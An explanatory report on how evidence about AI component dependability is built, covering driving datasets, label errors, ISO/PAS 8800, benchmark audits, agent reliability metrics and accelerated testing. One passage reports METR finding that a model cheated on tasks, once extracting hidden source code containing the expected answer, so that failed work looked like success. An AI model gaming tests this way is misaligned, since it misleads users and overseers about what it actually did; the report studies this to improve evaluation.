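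A detector can learn the wrong thing even from a large and varied dataset. Waymo blurs faces and licence plates in its images to protect privacy. A network trained on those images could in principle learn to treat a blurred patch as a sign of a person, and would then do worse on real streets, where faces are not blurred. Comparing its results on the same images of people with and without the blur would test for this, because only the suspect feature changes. Only Waymo could run this test on its own images, because outsiders do not have the unblurred originals.

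Checking whether a dataset matches the application requires data from the place of use. A developer can compare the weather, speeds and lighting in the dataset with driving logs from that place, and then test on new examples from it. Lisus and colleagues found that many leading algorithms for working out a vehicle's position had adapted too closely to simple roads and became much less accurate on harder routes.

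Bloomfield and colleagues sensibly treat a detector's speed and its recognition performance differently. They accept that a test on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, can show that a detector processes 20 images a second, because speed hardly depends on the training data. They doubt that the test could show how well the detector recognises objects in a specific application.

### Errors in the labels

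Every miss rate depends on the labels being right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked the labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used trained models to flag examples where the prediction disagreed strongly with the label, and crowd workers confirmed an error in 51% of these. From this they estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image recognition dataset. The true rates may be higher, since nobody checked the examples that the models did not flag.

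ResNet-50 still outperformed the smaller ResNet-18 on the corrected ImageNet labels. But ResNet-50 had reproduced more of the labelling mistakes, and it would have fallen behind if the share of originally mislabelled images had been about six percentage points higher. A developer with a higher share of mislabelled data than ImageNet could therefore pick the worse model by relying on the uncorrected score.

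The size of the error matters for a safety claim even when the ranking holds. If 3.3% of the labels in the night-time test mark something that is not a pedestrian, a perfect detector would appear to miss about ten of the 300 labelled pedestrians, and the test allows only 13 misses.

Missing labels can make a detector look better than it is, because failing to detect an unlabelled pedestrian does not count as a miss. This is a particular worry when software writes the labels. NVIDIA labels its clips automatically, and Waymo generated the boxes around road users in its Motion data with a model trained on its Perception data. If the labelling model and the detector both overlook a person in a dark coat, the score does not count the error. People should therefore relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. If they check 1,000 images and find no errors, the share of images with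 an error is probably below 0.3%.

### What documentation records, and what ISO/PAS 8800 expects

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021), proposes that the creators of every dataset supply written answers to a standard set of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, puts part of this information, including the licence, the version and the structure of the records, into a file that software can read and use to load the right data files. Neither a datasheet nor a Croissant file shows that the information in it is true or that the data suit a particular car.

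*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset lifecycle recommended by ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance for AI components in vehicles. Developers derive requirements for the dataset from the safety requirements and the operational design domain, design the dataset, and then collect and label the data. In the first three stages, they also analyse how a flaw in the data could lead to harm. During verification, they check the dataset against the written requirements, and during validation, they check whether it is suitable for its intended use. Maintenance continues after release because roads and vehicles change.

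The guidance names nine properties that a dataset should have. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm looked for evidence of each in the publications behind three well-known datasets. The three include KITTI, which dates from 2013, and nuScenes, which contains 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore.

| Property | Evidence that would show it | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
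| Accuracy | Labelling rules, quality checks or a measured error rate | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Completeness | Targets for coverage, or checks for missing metadata | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Correctness | Data correspond to the real events | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Independence | Rules for separating training and test data, and a check for overlap | Partial | None | None |
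| Integrity | Protection against corruption and processing errors | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Representativeness | Comparison with the intended conditions of use | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Temporality | A policy for ageing data and updates | None | Partial | Partial |
| Traceability | Material for reconstructing how someone used the data | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Verifiability | Objective, repeatable evaluation | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

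The ratings cover only what the publications document, so a dataset may be better than its rating suggests. Still, all three datasets rate well on what researchers need to repeat an experiment and poorly on what a safety argument needs, such as coverage and representativeness.

The clearest case is the independence of training and test data. Abbaspour and colleagues report a study by Lilja and colleagues of models that draw road maps from camera images. In the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets, the training and test portions often showed the same places. When Lilja and colleagues separated the portions geographically, the models performed significantly worse, and the results cast doubt on some earlier conclusions about which designs work best.

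A dataset can also meet a written requirement and still be weak evidence. One of Abbaspour and colleagues' sample requirements is a test set of at least 2,200 real frames, which eleven 20-second clips at ten frames a second would satisfy. Another allows only pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden, so a dataset that follows it provides no evidence about how the component handles someone who has just begun to step out from behind a van. These examples are meant to illustrate test methods, not to recommend values, but they show that an auditor has to judge the requirement as well as the dataset's compliance with it.

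### Disclosure for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chat services, outsiders can usually see only a description of the training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers who put a new model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template covers the types of data and their approximate size, the names of large public datasets, and whether the developer used licensed, user or synthetic data. For material collected from the web, developers must list the top 10% of internet domains by volume, though small companies can list fewer.

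The summary mainly helps copyright holders and others with a legal interest find out whether a developer used their material. An engineer can learn almost nothing from a list of domains about whether a model was trained on enough examples of a rare drug interaction.

Companies vary widely in how much they voluntarily disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on this disclosure. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the index had also changed its criteria. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose far more than its competitors do.

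### What is usually missing

Even well-documented datasets tend to leave out how their makers decided where and when to drive. Xu and colleagues publish more than most, including their search criteria, but they keep the city names confidential, so an outsider cannot compare the data with the weather or traffic there. The dataset also omits the driving that the reviewers rejected, so nobody else can judge whether they removed only easy cases. The shares of construction zones and cyclists in the dataset depend on what the team searched for, so they do not give an operational profile.

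Version histories are often incomplete. Xu and colleagues count 4,021 segments in the End-to-End data, where Waymo lists 5,000. They put the total at about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would come to about 22 hours. These differences may have simple explanations, but researchers who want to repeat a published result need to know which files it used. Waymo documents its Perception data better, with version numbers and notes on changes such as improved labels for motorcyclists. NVIDIA can require users to delete earlier versions, and its licence expires twelve months after the download, so the evidence for a published claim may disappear.

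The most valuable information missing from published datasets is the link between the data and the component's failures in use. Many developers already have this link, because the retraining loop that Abbaspour and colleagues describe starts from wrong predictions that the company has flagged in vehicles in service. Someone inside the company can trace a missed pedestrian to the examples added afterwards and check whether the next version still misses similar pedestrians. An outsider cannot do this with the finished dataset, because it does not show which images were added in response to a failure.

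## What benchmark scores can support

Outsiders can often look up a component's benchmark scores even when they cannot trace its failures to its training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare components on the same task. To use a score as evidence for a dependability claim, which covers situations nobody has tested, an assessor has to assume that the items represent real use, that the scoring is correct, that the developer did not train the component on the items, that the component in use has the same configuration as the one tested, and that the metric counts the errors that cause harm.

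A test that is somewhat too easy can still help in choosing between two detectors, because the better one will usually score higher. But the test can understate how often a detector misses stop signs, so it may not support a claim that the detector misses fewer than two in a thousand.

### What a detector's scores support

The assurance templates by Bloomfield and colleagues list test results for vehicle sensors next to claims that those results might support. They call the claims rather speculative, and each one needs something that the test did not measure:

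| Test result | Claim it might support | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 processes at least 20 COCO images a second, with a mean average precision of at least 0.5 | The software is of good quality and fast enough | The car's hardware resembles the test hardware |
| YOLOv3, retrained on traffic lights, has a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.85 | It finds 87% of traffic lights in the application | The images represent the place of use, and retraining did no harm |
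| A tracker lost 19% of pedestrians over 20 consecutive images | It identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second | A second is soon enough at the car's speed |
| Two detectors with different cameras each have a recall of 0.85 | Both miss the same vehicle only 2% of the time | Their misses are independent |
| With GPS and a map, a system found every traffic light in a test | It finds 95% of the lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60% confidence | The map is up to date, and the car stays in Vitoria |

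Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Detectors attach a confidence value to each detection, and developers choose the threshold above which a detection counts. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Average precision summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. The COCO figure averages this over object categories and ten levels of strictness about how closely the detector's box must match the labelled one.

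A mean average precision of 0.5 therefore does not correspond to any failure rate. A car runs its detector at one threshold, and a horse matters less to its safety than a pedestrian. The rule for judging boxes is also a poor guide to harm. It divides the area the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. A box that is 41% too large in each dimension scores 0.5, as does a box of the right size that is shifted by 18% of its width and height. The oversized box would probably still make the car brake, but the shifted one might place a pedestrian outside the car's path.

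The traffic-light result is closer to a safety claim because it concerns the right objects at one threshold. However, Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as finding traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, whereas recall is the percentage of individual lights found. If every image showed two lights and the detector missed them independently, 87% recall would mean finding both in only 76% of images.

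The claim about Vitoria is rightly more cautious, because the study behind it gave few details of the conditions. About eighteen lights without a miss would be enough to support it under the failure-free formula.

### Allowing for what the test leaves out

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, show how an assessor could quantify some of these assumptions. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. It fails if it misses a sign without warning the car that its answer is doubtful, and the target is a failure probability below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 representative images, a component with a failure probability of exactly 0.002 would fail 200 times on average. To give the required confidence, the test has to find fewer than 149 failures.

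Some driving will take place outside the conditions that the test covers, for example after the car crosses into France. Nobody can test everything outside those conditions, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If 0.05% of inputs come from outside the tested conditions, the failure probability within them has to be below about 0.0015. A monitor that catches doubtful answers raises this limit. If it catches 85 of 200 failures in a test, the assessor can count on it to catch about 30%, which raises the limit to about 0.0021.

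Wrong labels make the requirement much stricter. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong and each wrong label hides a failure, the test allows fewer than 64 misses instead of 149. If 0.2% are wrong, no result can support the claim, because the hidden failures alone reach the target failure rate.

The calculation treats the 100,000 images as independent, and Kläs and colleagues name correlation among the images as a threat to its validity. Suppose the images come from video, with forty of each sign and the illustrative correlation of 0.5 used earlier for pedestrians. They would be equivalent to about 4,900 independent images, and a sample of that size allows no misses at 99.99% confidence.

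### From one image to a whole journey

Correlation has an even larger effect when an assessor uses a score per image to predict failures per journey. Suppose a car passes twenty traffic lights on each journey and takes ten images of each light, with the recall of 0.87 from the table. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss a given light in all ten images with probability 0.13^10, or about 1.4 in a billion, and this would happen on about one journey in 36 million. If the detector instead detected each light in either all ten images or none, it would miss 13% of lights completely, and 94% of journeys would include at least one such light.

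A few difficult lights are enough to make the first figure useless. If the detector cannot detect 1% of lights at all, perhaps because the sun is behind them, and its misses on the rest are independent, its recall can still be 0.87, but the car now misses a light on 18% of journeys.

Testers should therefore use whole image sequences and count the lights or pedestrians that the system misses. One system in the report by Bloomfield and colleagues detected all the red lights in its test data within 1.6 seconds, at least 80 metres away. An engineer can compare this result with the car's stopping distance, but can't do the same with recall per image. Results for sequences still need careful interpretation, as the pedestrian tracker shows. If "lost" means what it does elsewhere in the report, it covers pedestrians whom the tracker followed for less than 20% of the time. The 81% not counted as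 lost could then include someone whom it followed in only four of the twenty images.

For each driving condition c, let n be the average number of encounters with lights or pedestrians on a journey, m the probability that the detector misses the whole encounter, and h the probability that the miss leads to harm. The expected number of harmful failures per journey is then

Σ n_c × m_c × h_c

A benchmark can help estimate m. The operational profile supplies n, and h depends on the rest of the car, the driver and other people on the road.

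A second camera lowers h, though probably by less than simple multiplication suggests. The 2% in the table is 0.15 × 0.15, the product of the two cameras' miss rates. In an invented example, one vehicle in ten appears in glare, where each camera misses 60% of vehicles, and each camera misses 10% of the others. Each camera still has a recall of 0.85, but both cameras miss 4.5% of vehicles, even if their misses are independent within each condition.

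### What audits of benchmarks have found

Calculations like these assume that the score is correct. Recent audits of benchmarks for general-purpose AI models found that the scoring was often wrong, with error rates far above the 3.3% label error rate that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for older test sets.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a problem and the existing code, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of the audited problems. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the description,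 and others checked for features that the description did not include.

The figure of 59.4% covers only the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI chose because they were hard for o3. That is 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the other 362 may contain more. If correct solutions fail on all 82, a model with no exposure to the hidden tests can score at most about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement.

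OpenAI also checked whether benchmark problems had leaked into training data. It used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on release notes from a later version of the software. Readers cannot assume that leakage raises scores by as much as flawed tests lower them.

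In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken. Experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. Nobody reviewed the remaining 445 tasks in the same depth.

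Some of the broken tests were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The leading model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), but at most 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and at most 482 by the engineers'. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or at least 105 by the engineers'. A user cannot tell how many of those passes came from lenient tests, lucky guesses or leaked answers.

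OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks the industry uses, because its models compete on both. But the problems are public, so anyone who doubts the audits can inspect the problems themselves.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed and maintains. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, Epoch AI released a second version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Only twelve of the remaining 338 problems are public, so Epoch AI had to do this work itself, and outsiders have to take most of the corrections on trust.

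Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked similarly on the corrected version of the benchmark, but all scored higher. The original version therefore ranked models reasonably well but understated how often they were right, which is what a reliability claim needs.

### Differences in the test set-up

A language model that writes code or uses other tools runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results. Its benchmark score depends on the model, the scaffold and how much computing the tester allows. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI on why its score for OpenAI's o3-mini differed from OpenAI's own. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing or a different set of questions, but said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

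The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, documents its hardware and scaffold in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and it checked the set-up by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. A company that plans to rely on a model would still need to repeat the test with its own scaffold and settings.

### Whether success repeats

Even a correct score for the right configuration is an average, so systems that behave very differently can get the same score. Suppose two agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by taking actions, each succeed on 90% of attempts. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the second always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth. If each agent tries every task eight times, the first will succeed all eight times on about 43% of tasks, and the second on 90%. The second is much easier to use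 safely, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics that separate reliability from average success. To measure the consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, calculate its success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. With enough runs, the first agent would score 0.64 and the second 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds on a random half of its attempts should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average.

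The other metrics cover robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is the success rate after a change, such as a tool timeout or a reworded request, divided by the original rate. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations, where severity ranges from 0.25 to 1.

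Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster, and the leading developers' models had similar results. This is good evidence that accuracy is a poor substitute for reliability, although two benchmarks cannot represent the many ways people use agents. Another language model judges whether the agent broke a rule, so the safety results also depend on those judgments being correct.

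A high safety score can also be misleading, because an agent that does the most severe kind of damage in one task out of a hundred would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall average and treat it as a separate constraint. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports every metric separately and asks testers to set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, so that a developer cannot choose a favourable threshold afterwards. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds a stricter definition of success, in which every repeated run must also leave files and records in the correct state and have no side effects.

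A model's success rate also depends on the length of the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The 80% time horizon is shorter, but many uses require a success rate far above 80%. If a model had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours and an 80% horizon one fifth as long, and its odds of success fell as a fixed power of task length, its 99% horizon would be only about three minutes. This figure is an illustration and not a measurement, because a few faulty tasks could decide the result at such a high success rate.

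The figure of 11.3 hours comes from the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
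|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement of what the model can do. For a dependability claim, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because someone who asked for working software did not get it. But the resulting score combines attempts in which the model could not do the task with attempts in which it produced something that looked like success. Testers should report the second kind separately, because it is more dangerous to a user who does not check. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

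### Public and held-out test items

The audits point to a trade-off in publishing benchmark items, which lets outsiders check them but risks leaking them into training data. Private or held-out items are less likely to leak, but outsiders cannot check them, and FrontierMath shows that they can contain many errors. Private items are also not always hidden from every developer. OpenAI, which helped to fund FrontierMath, has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

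One compromise is to publish a sample of the benchmark's problems. If 42% of the problems in a benchmark have errors, the chance that twelve randomly chosen problems are all sound is about 0.1%, so a careful check of the sample would almost certainly find an error. If 5% have errors, the chance that all twelve are sound is 54%. Checking a small sample can therefore expose a very poor benchmark, but it cannot show that a benchmark is accurate enough for a demanding safety claim. The sample also has to be random, since an owner who picks the best problems will make the rest look better than they are.

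OpenAI suggests protecting published items with passwords and with canary strings, which are markers that developers can use to filter benchmark files out of their training data. Both depend on developers' cooperation, and neither helps once people have discussed the answers elsewhere. OpenAI also favours new tasks written privately by experts and graded by trained reviewers. This reduces leakage, but it is expensive and outsiders have to rely on the experts and reviewers. An owner could let independent specialists check the private items under a confidentiality agreement, and publish old items after replacing them. This is probably the best arrangement for a safety claim, because the test stays private while it is in use and anyone can examine it later.

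Mathematics can avoid this dilemma. Epoch AI also tests models on public problems that nobody had solved when it chose them, so there were no answers to leak. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Where possible, Epoch AI publishes a transcript and a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the reasoning. Few safety-critical tasks allow this. A proof checker cannot decide, for example, whether a dark shape beside the road is a pedestrian. Failure to solve an open problem is also very weak evidence of how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary work.

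## Experiments that make components fail on purpose

A good component seldom fails on ordinary inputs, so laboratories provoke failures to study, for example by adding noise to images, making one class rare in the training data, or injecting errors into one module to see what happens in the next. Raising the failure rate can also reduce the number of test cases needed to compare components. Suppose one detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 and another misses two (invented figures). To have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2.4 million pedestrians for each detector. If fog raises the miss rates to 5% and 10%, about 430 for each are enough.

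The smaller test shows which detector is better in fog. Whether the same one is better in clear weather is a separate question.

### Accelerated testing, from hardware to software

Hardware engineers have long had this problem, because a good circuit can last for decades. In accelerated life testing, they run parts under stress, such as high temperature or voltage, and calculate from the results how long the parts would last in normal use. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, give the basic relation:

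life in normal use = AF × life under stress

When the stress is heat, engineers often calculate the acceleration factor, AF, from the Arrhenius model, in which a chemical reaction runs at a rate of A exp(−E/kT). T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A and E are constants of the reaction. For example, if E is 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so 1,000 hours in an oven are equivalent to about nine years in use. This works only if the same reaction causes the failures at both temperatures.

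Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to AI in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists their three kinds of acceleration. Testers can run more tasks in the same time, give the system harder or corrupted data, or make its surroundings worse, for instance with bad weather or faulty tools. For AI agents, the stress might be a corrupted memory or a tool that crashes. Such tests can also show whether a system detects, contains and recovers from a failure.

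Estimating the failure rate in normal use from stress-test results is much harder for learned software than for hardware. Heat speeds up a process that is already under way in a hardware part, but adding noise to an image doesn't speed up any process in the network. A fixed network normally makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same image, so its failure rate in use depends on how often such images turn up. No physical law connects that frequency to the amount of noise a tester adds. One detector might fail 50 times as often on noisy images as on clean ones and another 5,000 times as often, so a factor measured on the first can't be used for the second. Results from deliberate attacks are even harder to convert into a failure rate for normal use, because the attacker picks inputs that might never occur by chance.

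Running more tasks in the same time avoids most of this difficulty, as long as the inputs are new and their mix stays the same. If a network always gives the same answer to the same image, a tester learns no more from replaying one day's images a hundred times than from running them once.

### DR-AIR, a repository for reliability data

Zheng and colleagues set up DR-AIR because academic researchers had little reliability data. Developers tend to measure accuracy and speed first, universities often lack test facilities, and companies treat their reliability data as proprietary. Existing datasets were scattered across disciplines that use different terms for the same things.

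The repository's creators distinguish six types of data, because each needs a different statistical model:

| Type of data | What it records | Example in DR-AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Whether a test passed or failed | Can be worked out from the failure times below |
| Count | Number of failures in a run | Images a classifier got wrong in each round of attacks |
| Continuous | A score | Accuracy under different class proportions |
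| Time to event | When a failure occurred | Position of each misclassified image in the test sequence |
| Recurrent events | Times of repeated failures in one system | Errors in a simulated car's perception modules |
| Degradation | Gradual decline | None |

Three of the six datasets that Zheng and colleagues describe come from laboratories or simulators. The others cover disengagements and collisions of test cars in California, and incidents involving AI systems in general.

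A summary file lists the datasets, and each dataset has its own folder, with a text file that explains its background, source and variables. Numerical data are in CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can open. Access is free, under the GPL-3.0 licence, which was written for software and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to do so on the same terms. Unlike the licences for Waymo's and NVIDIA's driving data, it doesn't restrict what people can use the material for.

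Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet seen any degradation data for AI, largely left out hardware, and could not review such a fast-moving field exhaustively. In hardware, degradation data record gradual wear, such as a tyre losing its tread, which shows a failure coming before it happens. A network's accuracy can fall as streets, vehicles and clothing change, even though its weights do not wear out. Recording that decline would mean testing the same unchanged version every month on newly labelled images from the road. The test data also include nothing from language models.

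The repository seems to have grown little since 2025, although its creators invited contributions. VT-SAIL, the Virginia Tech laboratory that two of them direct, lists the DR-AIR article as in press at a journal in 2026 but announces no new datasets for the repository. The case studies in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, published in September 2026, still use data from the original collection.

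### What the laboratory data show

A class, such as pedestrians at night, may be rare in the training data but common in use. Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this mismatch in *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*. They used two gene-expression datasets, KEGG and Bone Marrow, each with three equally common classes. From each dataset, they drew training sets in seven mixtures. In three mixtures, one class made up 98% and the others 1% each. In another three, two classes made up 49.5% each and the third 1%. In the last, all three classes had equal shares.

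They trained a convolutional neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on every mixture. They tested each model on data with equal shares, with the same shares as in training, and with the shares reversed. Seven mixtures, two algorithms, two datasets, three tests and three repetitions gave 252 results. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member (0.5 for guessing).

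Zheng and colleagues report that balanced training data generally gave better results and that XGBoost beat the neural network on both datasets. When the test data had equal shares of each class, the average score on Bone Marrow ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.85 for the neural network and from roughly 0.76 to 0.96 for XGBoost, depending on the training mixture. However, both algorithms did best on Bone Marrow when the training data had extra examples of the third class.

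The experiment is carefully planned, but two features limit what a developer can learn from it. The neural network received a full matrix for each pair of genes, while XGBoost received only the matrix's row sums, column sums and one other summary, so a difference in their results could come from the inputs as well as the algorithms. Lian and colleagues also kept the size of the training set fixed, so a class with a 1% share had only about 80 or 90 examples. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having too few examples, a distinction a developer would want to make before deciding whether to collect more data.

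Faddi and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on an image classifier. According to Zheng and colleagues, Faddi's team trained a neural network on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, until it reached a threshold such as 70% accuracy. They used the other 10,000 images to create attacks by two methods. One changes each pixel in a single step, in the direction that increases the network's error. The other does this in many small steps. The team mixed the altered images with clean ones, counted the network's mistakes, retrained it on the mixture, and repeated the cycle, for example 30 times.

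Accuracy fell at first, then recovered and rose above its earlier level as retraining continued. This shows that a network can learn to resist the kinds of attack included in its retraining, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks. The retraining images also appear to come from the same pool as the test images, so part of the recovery may be familiarity with those images. The attacks went up to a strength of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change that large can replace the whole image.

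Each failure time in this dataset is a misclassified image's position in the sequence, so shuffling the images would change the failure times. Converting them into hours of use requires knowing how often such images arrive.

Pan and colleagues (2024) studied how errors spread inside a simulated car. One module detected objects in two dimensions and another in three, using cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A third module combined their results to locate each object. The team injected errors into the two detection modules at chosen times and probabilities, and recorded when each module failed. They did this in seven 20-second scenarios with clear weather or with constant or intermittent snow, rain or fog.

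Their model splits the locating module's error rate into a baseline, for errors the module makes by itself, and a triggered part, for errors that start in the detectors. Suppose the baseline is 0.02 errors a second, the detectors miss 0.1 objects a second, and each miss triggers 0.3 locating errors on average (invented figures). The total is 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.05 errors a second. Halving the detectors' misses would cut the total by 30%, compared with 20% for halving the baseline, so an engineer should start with the detectors.

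In the published comparison, this model predicted errors more accurately than models that treat each module separately. This is good evidence that ignoring the links between modules loses information. The size of the effect may be different in a real car if real errors don't resemble the injected ones. Fog, for example, can affect the cameras and the lidar at once.

### Weighting the results by real use

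These experiments can compare designs under the same conditions and trace how a fault becomes a failure. None of them gives a failure rate for a component in use, because the experimenters decided how often each mixture, attack or injected error occurred. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* makes the same distinction for groups of AI agents, where controlled tests can reveal mechanisms but estimating field failure rates also requires deployment records.

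Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, offer a way to connect test results with use. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and calculate

λ = Σ Op_i × λ_i

Here λ_i is the probability that the component misclassifies an input from region i, and Op_i is the probability that the next input comes from that region. The Op_i values form the operational profile, and λ is the probability that the component misclassifies the next input in real use.

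With invented figures for a pedestrian detector and only three regions, the calculation looks like this:

| Region | Share of pedestrians | Miss rate | Misses per 10,000 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Rain | 8% | 1% | 8 |
| Fog | 2% | 10% | 20 |
| Total | 100% | 0.37% | 37 |

A laboratory that tested equal numbers of pedestrians in each region would find a miss rate of 3.7%, ten times too high.

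The method also carries the uncertainty in each estimate through to the result. If the share of pedestrians in fog has a standard error of half a percentage point and the miss rate in fog has a standard error of one point, about 85% of the variance in the fog term comes from the share. In that case, better weather data would improve the estimate more than further tests in fog would.

Dong and colleagues use far smaller regions. They assume that every input within a small enough region has the same correct label, estimate the operational profile from a dataset, and measure λ_i by testing random inputs in each region. In their simplest example, from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set, the inputs are points on a square that could stand for red and green traffic lights. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate over all cells was 0.30%, but weighting the cells by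 the operational profile raised it to 0.49% because the mistakes were concentrated where inputs were common.

The second figure is open to doubt. The method assumes that the dataset follows the operational profile. If it does, the error rate on test data, which was 1.8%, should estimate the same probability. Dong and colleagues take the low average over the cells as a sign that the model is robust. The average could also be low because the method accepts the model's own most frequent answer as correct in cells without data. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors there.

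The stated upper bound, also about 0.49%, looks too tight as well. It matches the published variance only if that number is actually a standard deviation, and if it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%. Readers can check this using the public code.

Images have too many possible regions to test them all. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and splitting each value's range in two would already give 2 to the power of 196,608 regions. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images to a handful of features, estimate the profile from those, and test only a sample of regions. The result also depends on whether the compression keeps the features that matter.

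Experiments by Dong and colleagues show why performance under stress is a poor guide to reliability by itself. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier on attacked images raised its error on ordinary test images from 8.5% to 16.3%, although its estimated failure probability fell, because that estimate also counts slightly altered images. For a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers present this as a case where making a model more robust may make it less reliable overall.

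### What outsiders could put into the formula

To estimate λ_i, an outsider needs labelled examples from each region and a way to run the component on chosen inputs. Both are possible for an open detector such as YOLOv3, which Dong and colleagues used in their robots. A customer might be able to test a closed product this way if it accepts test images, but a detector sealed inside a car is much harder to test.

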